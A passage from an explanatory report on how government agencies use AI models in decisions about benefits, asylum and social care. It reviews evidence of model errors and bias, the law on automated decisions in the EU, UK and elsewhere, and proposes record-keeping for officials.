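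The blocks had to stay in place from 5 November 2024 to 5 November 2026, so the order no longer requires the department to maintain them. The separate direction to staff had no end date. The order also required four progress reports, the last due in September 2026, and allowed the department to ask for changes if the technology or its own safeguards improved. OVIC's web page on the investigation, last updated in September 2024, does not record the outcome of the reports or of any request for changes.

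OVIC enforces privacy law, which limited what it could find. If a worker had used a secure internal tool to produce an accurate report without thinking about the child, the department would have met both duties it breached here. It might still have misled the court, which expects the worker's own assessment.

### Care records with the gender changed

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in Large Language Models in long-term care*, found a fault that, unlike the doll passage, a caseworker could not detect by reading one summary, however carefully. He took social workers' descriptions of 617 older people's care needs from a London council's records and used a model to make a second version of each with the gender changed. "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith", with the same illnesses and flat. Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths, giving 29,616 summaries.

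Llama 3, a model from Meta, treated men and women alike on every measure. Google's Gemma did not.

| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Terms for physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Terms for mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |

In one pair, Gemma wrote that a man had gone into hospital after a fall and received treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19. From the same record, it wrote that a woman had gone into hospital because of a fall and "subsequent health complications". In another pair, it described an 84-year-old man as having a complex medical history and poor mobility, and the woman as independent "despite her limitations".

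The average difference was small. Across the 3,702 summaries Gemma wrote for each gender, the men's contained one extra physical health term for every five or six. Because models vary from one run to the next, any single pair of summaries might differ by chance. The evidence of bias is the pattern across thousands of summaries. Rickman also found this pattern in about 400 invented records.

He searched the summaries for 54 medical terms to see whether the models had invented diagnoses for men. He found only 18 invented terms in nearly 1.6 million opportunities, so the problem was mostly omissions from the women's summaries. This matters for the duty to consider relevant material because English councils allocate care according to need, and a summary that turns delirium into "complications" leaves out part of that need. Checking each sentence of a summary will not reveal omissions, and the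 official never sees the summary that the model would have written about a man.

However, nobody in the study made any decisions about care, so it does not show that women would have received less of it. Rickman expects summaries to matter most when a manager is allocating a case or a worker is new to it, and thinks a later visit would correct some of the effect but probably not all. He tested small models on descriptions of at most 500 words, because longer ones exceeded his computer's memory. According to Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care*, Google responded that Gemma was by then in its third generation. That is a fair reason not to apply the figures to newer models, but it also means that a council has to repeat the test whenever its supplier changes the model. Llama 3 and Gemma produced different results, so a council cannot assume how a new model will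 perform.

### AI notes of social work visits

Social workers in Britain increasingly record their conversations and let an AI tool write the case note. *Scribe and prejudice* (Parker, 2026) reports that 85 local authorities were using one such tool in 2025. Parker is an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that published a study of these tools in February 2026. Its researchers conducted 39 interviews across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, mostly with social workers who had used the tools.

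Most of the social workers were enthusiastic. Some said the tools had halved the time they spent on documents, and that they could work normal hours for the first time in years. Many listened better when they did not have to take notes. But some notes contained the wrong names or details about someone's cat, and one worker found that a tool had recorded suicidal thoughts the client had never mentioned. The worker deleted the passage and told the researchers that the error "could have had implications further on down the road", according to Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*.

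In *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar transcript from the Scottish children's care centre CELCIS, Oliver Bruff, one of the institute's researchers, described how people checked these notes. Some social workers went through every line and saved no time. Others spent two minutes looking for glaring errors, then pasted the note into the council's system. Nobody reported having let an error through, but several had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' notes. These accounts cannot all be right, and people more easily notice errors that others missed than errors they missed themselves.

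A social worker is better placed to check a note than an asylum caseworker is to check a summary, because the social worker was in the room. Someone who heard the conversation an hour ago should notice an invented remark about suicide, but is less likely to notice it a week later or with six notes to approve. A judge or another social worker who relies on the note to decide where a child should live did not hear the conversation, so the two-minute check may be the only one made by anyone with first-hand knowledge.

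Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services for Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, told the same webinar that his staff's tool was in effect a Dictaphone and a typist. His council trained 1,100 staff and has about 300 regular users, who must edit every note and take responsibility for it. In a pilot, the tool saved up to nine hours a week. The comparison is fair for a transcript but less so for a summary or a list of agreed actions, because a typist does not choose what to leave out. Some social workers told the institute that the tools took away their professional judgment and voice.

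Morgan also said that managers check that records are personal to the family and do not look as though AI wrote them. The first aim is sensible, but the second could do harm if staff meet it by polishing the prose, because the lawyer in the Victorian case caught the false picture of the parents partly because the report read like AI text.

People also care whether social workers check the AI notes written about them. Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, tested this in an experiment with carers in England. Each carer read about a care assessment in which the social worker took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked the summary, or used the tool with no mention of a check. Meers said at the webinar that ratings fell sharply on almost every measure of fairness when no check was mentioned. With a check, the AI version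 scored higher than handwritten notes on transparency and on whether the assessment gathered enough information for a fair decision. It scored lower on privacy and on whether the official treated the person as more than a case. Public support therefore depends heavily on this check, which can take from two minutes to an hour depending on the office.

### Nevada's appeal rulings

Nevada's plan to have a model draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals took longer than the state expected. Officials approved the contract with Google in August 2024. In March 2026, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the state had spent $1.1 million of a planned $2.6 million and would start using the tool within weeks. An opinion piece on the same site, *Wrong answers, faster*, says the state has since introduced the tool and that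 claimants cannot opt out.

When staff tested the tool on old appeals, it sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or failed to gather information from all the documents. The second fault would be serious in any system that relies on a summary. Christopher Sewell, head of the employment department, said both problems had been fixed. The contract requires that state workers consider the tool's decision correct 90% of the time, and the state wants a somewhat higher rate. At 90%, one draft in ten would be wrong, and the claimant would depend on the human referee to notice the error.

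The referee is well placed to notice errors in the draft because the referee also conducts the hearing. After questioning the employer and the worker, the referee knows things that the transcript may not convey and does not have to learn the facts from the draft. In this respect, Nevada's arrangement satisfies the principle in *Morgan* that the one who decides must hear. Its weakness is still that disagreeing with the draft creates extra work.

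The tool saves less time than the state's figure of five minutes suggests. A department spokesperson said that human review could add 10 to 30 minutes, for a total of 15 to 35. Without the tool, a ruling takes between 10 minutes and several hours. A three-hour ruling would therefore take at most about a fifth of the time, but the simplest rulings would take longer than before. When the plan became public in 2024, Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* quoted a warning that the state would save the time it wanted only if the review was "very cursory". A half-hour review of a difficult appeal is not cursory, but nobody outside the department knows how long referees will spend on reviews after the tool has been right 50 times in a row.

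Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (May 2025) reported officials' claim that the system had already made the appeals process four times faster. Ten months later the state was still testing it on old appeals, so the figure presumably came from trials rather than from rulings sent to claimants.

### How often officials disagree, and whether they are right

These investigations and evaluations mostly measured accuracy, privacy and time. OVIC asked whether personal information was correct and secure. Bruff found that councils tend to evaluate note-taking tools for efficiency, because they buy them to cope with staff shortages and have to show a saving. The Home Office measured minutes saved and counted faulty summaries. Some agencies publish less. The Disclosure and Barring Service, which decides who may not work with children in most of the UK, now gives its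 caseworkers an AI summary with every referral, about 1,200 a month. It has published no accuracy figure, according to Illingworth's *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (2026).

Accuracy and time are worth measuring, but they don't show whether officials are still making the decisions. To learn that, an agency has to know how often officials depart from the model's output. Suppose Nevada's tool is right in 90% of 1,000 appeals. Careful referees would change about 100 of the drafts. If they change only 20, they have signed at least 80 wrong rulings. The state could easily make this comparison because its procedure already identifies every draft that a referee revises.

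The number of changes alone is not enough. The figures below are invented and assume two offices that each receive 1,000 drafts, with 100 of them wrong in each office.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts that referees correct | 45 | 10 |
| Right drafts that referees spoil | 5 | 40 |
| Total changes | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong rulings issued | 60 | 130 |

Office A's referees remove 40 errors overall by overriding the tool, while office B's add 30 and would have done better to accept every recommendation. An auditor who counted overrides would rate the two offices equally independent, because both override the tool in 5% of cases. An agency that simply urges its staff to disagree more often may end up adding errors, as office B does.

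*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) examined responses to an older type of tool, using verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions about families. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle and seldom changed a decision to match the score. They did not oppose such tools on principle, but explained their disagreements by saying that the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and took no account of context. These findings are some evidence that automation bias does not occur everywhere, though a caseworker who judges independently of a score can still be wrong.

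It is harder to tell whether an official disagreed with a language model than with a risk score. A risk score remains a separate number that an auditor can compare with the decision, but a generated paragraph becomes part of the official's own document. To find any disagreement, the agency has to save the draft and compare it with the signed version. Counting the edits is a poor substitute for reading them. For example, the Victorian worker claimed to have modified ChatGPT's text, but could have corrected every American spelling in the report without changing the sentence about toys.

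To find out whether officials are right to agree with the model, an agency needs an answer that the model has not influenced. Nevada could ask a second referee to decide a random sample of 100 appeals from the recording and documents, without seeing the draft. At three hours each, that would take 300 hours. If the tool saves nearly two and a half hours on each difficult ruling, the state would recover that time after about 125 difficult rulings.

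Where the law leaves a real choice, as it does with Ruth Calder's mobility supplement, a second official may reach a different answer from the first without either being wrong. An agency could still test the influence of the model's recommendation by giving the same claims to two groups of officials and showing the recommendation to only one. If that group refused 60% of the claims and the other refused 45%, the recommendation would be determining the outcome of some claims, even if a court would uphold every refusal.

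## What must officials do and write down when they use AI?

Few rules require an agency to keep a model's draft, but without it the agency can't compare the draft with the version an official signed. Data protection statutes in the European Union and Britain regulate decisions that a machine effectively makes alone, and most of their protection ends once a person takes a real part in the decision. Government policies on AI apply more broadly, but they mainly cover how agencies should document their tools, with much less on what an official should write down in an individual case.

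### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union treats this as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that provides safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Read literally, the word "solely" would also let an organisation avoid the ban by having someone sign the automated decision.

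The Court narrowed that escape in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The judges feared that a narrower reading would let companies circumvent Article 22. It would also leave OQ with nobody to ask for an explanation, since SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

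Suppose a benefits department's model recommends refusals, and officials refuse in almost every case where it does. On the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, the recommendation could count as the decision even though a person signed each letter, in which case the department would need a law authorising the practice. Hamburg's data protection commissioner saw this implication on the day of the judgment. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports the commissioner's comment that AI systems, like credit agencies, often do preparatory work for decisions.

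This test may suit claimants better than the common-law rules do, because it depends on what happens across many cases rather than on one official's state of mind. It is also cruder, because the Court relied on how often a low score led to refusal, not on whether bank staff had thought about the applications. Careful officials with an excellent tool would also follow it nearly every time, and *SCHUFA* gives them no obvious way to show that they used their own judgment.

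The ruling restricts other uses of a model less. A letter drafted after the official has decided is hardly a decision, and neither is the answer to a question about policy. Summaries are harder to classify. If a summary leaves out the diary kept by Ruth Calder's sister, it may settle Calder's claim for the mobility supplement as surely as a low score settled OQ's loan application, but it contains no verdict on Calder. Still, the Court read "decision" broadly, to cover acts that affect a person in many ways, so a claimant could at least argue that such a summary counts as one.

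In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court considered what explanation people can demand. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The assessment company then gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She had to be able to understand it, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

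The word "actually" calls for a report of what happened, so a language model's fluent justification of a score would not satisfy it. An agency could comply by running the same request many times with one detail changed and telling Calder how often the recommendation changed. For example, it could move the diary's account of the two days in bed to the first page.

However, this right applies only to decisions that fall under Article 22, so an official who consults a model and then really decides owes no such explanation. The Court also said that CK could obtain the credit profile itself through the ordinary right of access to personal data, which does not depend on automation. That may be more useful to Calder, because a generated summary of her health is presumably her personal data too. If so, an agency in the EU that still had the summary would have to give her a copy on request, unless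 an exemption applied, but she would have to know to ask.

EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a 2026 draft compromise between the member states no longer included a proposed rewrite that would have weakened Article 22.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

Britain kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU and has now replaced it. Under section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026). They remove the general ban, so an organisation may now usually leave a significant decision to a machine if it tells the person affected about the decision and lets them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention.

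A stricter rule covers sensitive information, including information about health. A machine may not take a significant decision based on it unless the person has explicitly consented, or the decision serves a substantial public interest and is authorised by law or necessary for a contract. Calder's claim is almost entirely about her health, so if an official signs a model's refusal without real involvement, the department will have to find a legal basis for an automated decision that it thought a person was making. The file on Martin Hale, the claimant whose care-home wages went unreported, is about earnings and telephone calls, so the stricter rule does not apply. An official who was equally inattentive in his case would comply with these provisions as long as Hale received the four safeguards, but would still breach the ordinary duty to decide personally.

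The Act does not define "meaningful". It requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision depends on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, specifying when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. A future government could use that power to declare a brief review sufficient for a whole class of cases. The test for the intelligence services is looser, requiring only that a person had an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the decision. The different wording suggests that officials in other public bodies must actually use that opportunity.

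The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in Britain, has tried to make the test more concrete. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft it published on 31 March, says the person involved should review the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, have the discretion and authority to change the decision, and take account of the relevant data. They should also have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. These requirements apply to every decision, so checking a sample is not enough, because the decisions outside it would have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as human involvement either.

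The draft then says that organisations should keep "a record of how the human was involved". This is the closest that British data protection guidance comes to recommending a file note on each decision. But the draft says only "should", and it does not specify what the record should contain, so a ticked box might be enough. The guidance is also still a draft, and the ICO described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on advertising published on 13 November. The guidance will feed into a statutory code of practice, and Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that courts will have to take the code into account where it is relevant. If the code keeps the sentence about records, an agency without them will be in a much weaker position.

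Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes earlier advice that reviewers must not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation. Seven years later, the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) still found evidence that organisations were implementing meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

Even a perfect test would leave most consultations with a language model outside these rules. *What are the ADM safeguards?*, another part of the ICO's draft, distinguishes human intervention, which a person can request after an automated decision, from human involvement during the decision, which takes it outside the rules on automation. An official who reads a generated summary, thinks hard and refuses the claim is clearly involved, so the claimant gets none of the four safeguards under these provisions. This makes some sense, because the safeguards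 exist to supply the human judgment that an automated decision lacks. But a claimant also needs to know about a faulty summary when a conscientious official relied on it.

The test also doesn't address how an official's prompt frames the question. Suppose the official in Hale's case asks only for signs of fraud, studies the answer and freely decides to impose a penalty. The official has authority, uses it before the decision takes effect and may have excellent training. Under the test, this involvement is meaningful unless a court reads "relevant data" to include evidence the prompt steered the model away from.

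### The EU AI Act

Annex III of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists high-risk uses of AI, including assessing eligibility for public benefits and helping authorities examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits. A tool can therefore be high-risk even if it only assists officials. The supplier must design such a system so that people can oversee it, disregard its output and stay alert to automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. The agency must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and must tell applicants that it is using the system to make or assist decisions about them. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, the agency must also keep the automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months.

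None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed their start for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

It is less clear whether people can rely on Article 86 yet. It gives a person adversely affected by a decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The European Commission's *Article 86* shows that the right covers decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. The system need not have decided alone, so the right would fill the gap that *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* leaves. Article 86 is in a part of the Act that the postponement did not mention. It has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, and an Austrian ministry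 gave consumers the same date in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025). But the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so an agency could reply to a claimant today that no Annex III system is yet high-risk in law. That seems the better reading, although the legislature could easily have postponed Article 86 as well and did not.

After 2027, a system on the list will still not be high-risk if it performs only a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has finished, or prepares for an assessment without materially influencing it. Suppliers of summarising and drafting tools will probably rely on these exceptions. The exceptions do not cover systems that profile people, and a tool that evaluates how disabled a claimant is may well be profiling. A system's classification also depends largely on its intended purpose. An official who pastes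 a claim into a general chatbot is using a product that nobody intended for benefit decisions, so this use may attract the fewest duties even though it is the least controlled.

### What governments tell officials to record

Policies that governments write for their own staff could fill these gaps faster than legislation. The British government's AI Playbook of February 2025 has ten principles, including one that calls for meaningful human control at the right stages. Open Rights Group's barristers assessed the Home Office's asylum tools against the playbook. Under a separate policy, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, British central departments publish a description of each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public.

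Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments and covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment. A companion guide advises federal staff on generative AI. Australia revised its policy on the responsible use of AI in government in December 2025. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against Australian federal agencies, publishes a guide to automated decisions. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects.

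Gujarat's tax department issued its instructions on 18 August 2026, five days after the state's High Court questioned the order in *Faiz Enterprises* that cited invented judgments. The instructions are narrower and much more specific than the other documents.

| Document | Who is bound | What must be recorded | Are prompts kept? | Is the applicant told? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
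| UK AI Playbook | Nobody strictly; it guides government bodies | It recommends documenting systems and their controls | No specific rule | It recommends openness about AI use | No penalty of its own |
| UK transparency standard | Central departments and some other public bodies | A public description of each tool in scope | No | Only by reading the published description | No legal penalty |
| Canada's Directive | Federal departments | An impact assessment and the system's decisions | No specific rule | Notice and an explanation, depending on the system's impact | Internal compliance measures |
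| Canada's generative AI guide | Nobody strictly; it advises federal staff | Decisions that a tool supported | No specific rule | It recommends identifying AI content | No penalty of its own |
| Australia's AI policy | Most federal agencies outside defence and intelligence | A register of uses in scope and their impact assessments | No | By a general public statement from the agency | No legal penalty |
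| Australian Ombudsman's guide | Nobody strictly | It recommends an audit trail for automated decisions | No specific rule | It recommends openness about automation | Possible criticism after a complaint |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Most federal agencies | An inventory of uses and impact assessments | No | No general notice; human review or appeal where appropriate | The agency must stop using the tool, unless it grants a waiver |
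| Gujarat's instructions | State tax officers deciding cases | The original paragraph, if AI paraphrased a judgment | No reported duty | No reported duty | Contempt of court |

None of these documents clearly requires officials to save their prompts. Most of them regulate the tool, because they were written for systems that an agency buys, tests and runs the same way on every case. For a scoring system, a good description of the tool explains much of what happened to each claimant. A language model's answer depends on what the official asks, and two caseworkers with the same tool may ask it opposite questions about the same file. An applicant can learn from a published description of the Home Office's interview summaries what caseworkers are supposed to do with them, but not whether the caseworker on their own case opened the transcript.

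General public records laws may require an agency to keep some prompts. But those laws give the agency much discretion over what to keep, and an official may think that a chat with an AI, like a telephone call, is not a record.

Canada comes closest to covering an official who only consults a model. Its generative AI guide says that summarising a client's data can affect how an institution treats that person, and that the Directive applies if this use influences a decision about them. This is hard to reconcile with the immigration department's strategy, which classes summaries as administrative tasks outside the decision-making process. If the guide is right, a department can't avoid the Directive by using the model only for the early stages of the work.

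The American threshold is higher. "Principal basis" resembles the "draws strongly" test in *SCHUFA*, and like that test it does not cover an official who treats a model's answer as one factor among several. An agency can also argue that the principal basis was the file and that the model only described it. However, the sanction is having to switch off the tool, and an agency that depends on the tool will lose more from that than from a critical report.

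The Gujarat instructions require an officer to check every judgment, statutory provision, rule, circular and notification that AI has identified against an official source before using it in an order. LiveLaw's *AI-Generated Case Laws In Tax Order* (2026) reports that officers must also confirm that a judgment is authentic and still good law, consider the judgments that the taxpayer cites, and reproduce the original paragraph where a tool has paraphrased a court's reasoning. The last rule is the best designed in the table because it puts evidence of the check into the order itself, so the taxpayer, who has the strongest reason to find a mistake, can test it, which would not be possible with a bare statement that the officer "verified all citations".

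The instructions also call for human oversight and an independent application of mind, according to the summary in Taxo.online's *GST Cancellation Order Based on AI-Generated Non-Existent Case Laws Set Aside* (2026). But their detailed checks concern law, not facts, so an officer who relies on a faulty summary of a company's accounts breaks only the general requirement, which is much harder to enforce than a rule about quoting a paragraph.

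The High Court's threat of contempt gives the rules a force that the other documents lack, but it may also discourage officers from admitting that they used AI. The officer in *Faiz Enterprises* admitted it, but the next one risks punishment by a court and so has a stronger reason to blame a typing error. Since the instructions apply to material found through AI, an officer who hides their use of it may also escape the rule. It would be simpler to require every officer to open every judgment they cite, however they found it.

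### A tribunal judge's record

A British tribunal decision gives an example of what a decision-maker might disclose about using AI. In *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), Judge Christopher McNall of the First-tier Tribunal's tax chamber ended his decision with eight paragraphs about his use of AI. He was deciding which documents HMRC, the tax authority, had to hand over in eleven appeals about offshore trusts, with about £15 million at stake. Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* suggests that this was the first published British judicial decision of its kind.

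McNall named the tool as a private version of Microsoft's Copilot Chat supplied to judges. He had used it mainly to summarise the documents, treating the summaries as a first draft and satisfying himself that they were accurate. He did no legal research with it, and he wrote that the evaluation had been "entirely mine". He also explained that he thought the application was suited to this use of AI because the parties had agreed to a decision without a hearing, their arguments were entirely in writing, and he did not have to assess whether anyone was honest.

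He had no general obligation to disclose any of this, but the disclosure is useful because it tells a losing party that the judge used a summary of the papers. The party can then check whether the summary missed a submission. His explanation of why the method suited this case is even more useful, because it commits him to a limit. A reader could object if he later used the same method in a case that depended on a witness's honesty.

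But the decision does not include the prompts or the AI's output. McNall did not describe how he checked the summaries or say whether he found any mistakes in them. The check was at least feasible, since he listed only five sets of submissions and their enclosures. An asylum caseworker with a 50-page transcript and a daily target could also write that they had checked the summary, but that statement would deserve less confidence.

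In the same decision, McNall refused to accept HMRC's unsupported statement that its papers had moved between many offices and that it no longer had all the correspondence. He said that an assertion in a submission "is not evidence", and ordered HMRC to say when it last had any missing document and what had happened to it. His own account of checking the summaries is also an assertion, but his detailed reasons make it easier to believe, because in them he rejected parts of both sides' cases and designed a compromise that neither had proposed. An official who gives only two lines of reasons needs a fuller record of how they checked the AI's work.

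The dispute also suggests that records can matter many years later. In 2025 HMRC was looking for letters written between 2000 and 2009, and the taxpayers had eight documents from 2002 that were missing from its list. If an agency keeps its logs for only six months, the minimum under the EU AI Act, they could be gone before many appeals are heard. But the GDPR forbids organisations to keep personal data longer than necessary. An agency could address both problems by keeping the exchange with the model until the deadline for any challenge has passed or, if someone brings one, until the case ends.

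### A file note for Ruth Calder

The note below records one decision on Calder's claim, made by an official who uses the model better than the official in the earlier versions of her case. The department and its tool are invented, and the third column assumes British law applies.

| Item | What the official records | Does a rule require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional view, 10.05 | Probably refuse. The assessor saw her walk 250 metres. I would change my mind if she can't do that on most days. I have not read the diary yet. | No; good practice |
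| Prompt, 10.12 | Department's assistant, current standing instructions. "What evidence is there of how far Ms Calder can walk on good and bad days? Give page numbers and list anything unclear." | No; good practice |
| Output, 10.13 | Saved in full. It lists the diagnosis, the assessor's visit and a supportive diary, and suggests giving the diary little weight because her sister has no medical training. | No; good practice |
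| Checks, 10.15 to 11.20 | Read the file, including the whole diary. The output omits page 88, which records that walking 250 metres puts her in bed for two days. Opened the policy and read the exception for conditions that vary. | Considering the evidence is a legal duty; the ICO's draft recommends recording the official's part |
| Points rejected | The sister's lack of training. She wrote down what she saw, which takes no training. I also reject my provisional view. | No; good practice |
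| Final reasons | Ms Calder can walk 250 metres on a good day, but then spends two days in bed. I accept the diary, which fits the diagnosis and which nothing in the file contradicts. Her condition varies from day to day, so the exception applies. Pay the supplement. | Yes, where statute or fairness requires reasons |

Most of the note is voluntary. The official could lawfully write only the final reasons, and perhaps not even those if the law required no reasons for a successful claim. The third column would be different in other jurisdictions. Canada's Directive, if it applied, would require the department to document the decision. In the EU from December 2027, a high-risk tool's logs would probably preserve part of the exchange, and the department would have to tell Calder about the tool. In Gujarat, an officer who relied on a judgment that the model had paraphrased would have to quote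 the original.

The best evidence in this note is the provisional view, because the official wrote it first and then abandoned it for a reason found in the file. Few notes will record such a change. If the official had read the diary and still refused, perhaps because the bad days all fell during one short relapse, the entry would need to explain why. "Diary considered" would be true but nearly worthless. An entry such as "The diary covers three weeks in January, and she told the assessor in May that she walks to the shops daily" would let Calder answer the point and show a court that the official had thought about it.

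The prompt helps show why the model omitted page 88. In it, the official asked about good and bad days alike and did not mention refusal, despite leaning that way. Without the prompt, nobody could tell whether the model omitted the page by itself or because the official had asked only about what Calder could do. The department should look for the same omission in other claims if the model did it by itself, and train the official if the question caused it.

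### Will the notes become boilerplate?

An official who has to write such notes all day will soon find a sentence that fits every case. "I considered the AI output alongside all the evidence and reached my own decision" would be quick to paste and satisfy a literal reading of the ICO's draft. Worse, an official who has already accepted the model's answer can use the model to generate the note, including a made-up provisional view, doubt and rejected point, with page numbers.

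This is a serious objection to notes that officials write from memory, but a weaker one to records that the system makes. Software can save the prompt, the output and the time automatically. It can also block access to the tool until the official has entered a provisional view, and prevent the model from filling in that field. The official would then write only the first view, what the checks found and what the official rejected, which no one else can supply. Some officials would still type only "refuse". But an agency can easily find pasted text by comparing a few hundred notes, and such text can count against the agency, as stock sentences did in *Safarian*.

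Provisional views that an officer records before consulting an AI tool can be informative across many cases, even if each is very short. Suppose an officer followed a tool's reading of "hardship" in all 40 cases. Without provisional views, this is hard to judge, because nobody knows how often a careful officer would have agreed with the tool. If all 40 provisional views matched the tool's answers, the unbroken agreement is no sign of deference. If only 31 matched, the officer switched to the tool's answer nine times, and a court would want to see the reasons for those changes. The agency could make this comparison without reading any written explanations.

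Officials who write down a view before consulting a model may then defend it. One who has just typed "probably refuse" may ask the model for reasons to refuse. Researchers could test this by comparing the quality of decisions made by officials who record a view first and officials who don't. Until someone does, it seems sensible to keep the entry short and to require a line on what would change the official's mind, as in Calder's note. The method also fails when a model has labelled the case before the official opens it, because the official can't then form a first view uninfluenced by the model.

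### Will they use up the time saved?

Agencies adopt these tools to save time, so writing the note should not use up the time saved. The Home Office's interview summaries saved 23 minutes a case in its pilot. If the software records the prompt and output, the three entries that the official writes might take four minutes, though this figure is an assumption. At that rate, notes on 1,000 cases would take about 67 of the 383 hours saved. At ten minutes each, they would take 167 hours, and a manager could reasonably question whether they were worth the time.

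The hour that Calder's official spent reading the file should not count as time spent on the note, because the law already required the official to consider the diary. If proper checking uses up most of the time a tool saves, that loss comes from the existing duty to consider the evidence rather than from the note.

Agencies can also reduce the paperwork by requiring shorter notes when a decision depends less on the model. For a policy search, one line and a link to the policy are enough. Correcting the grammar of finished reasons needs no note if the system keeps both versions. A full note is appropriate when the model describes the evidence or recommends a decision, and it is most valuable for refusals, penalties and other decisions that someone is likely to challenge.

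An agency that still finds four minutes too long could require full notes only in a random sample of cases, chosen after the official has decided so that nobody knows in advance which cases will need them. But officials can't honestly record a provisional view after deciding, so every case would still need that entry and the automatic record. The sample would also fall short of the ICO's draft, under which agencies should record the human part in the decision and can't substitute spot checks for human involvement. Unlike a ticked box in every file, the sample would at least give the agency reliable evidence of how its officials use the tool.
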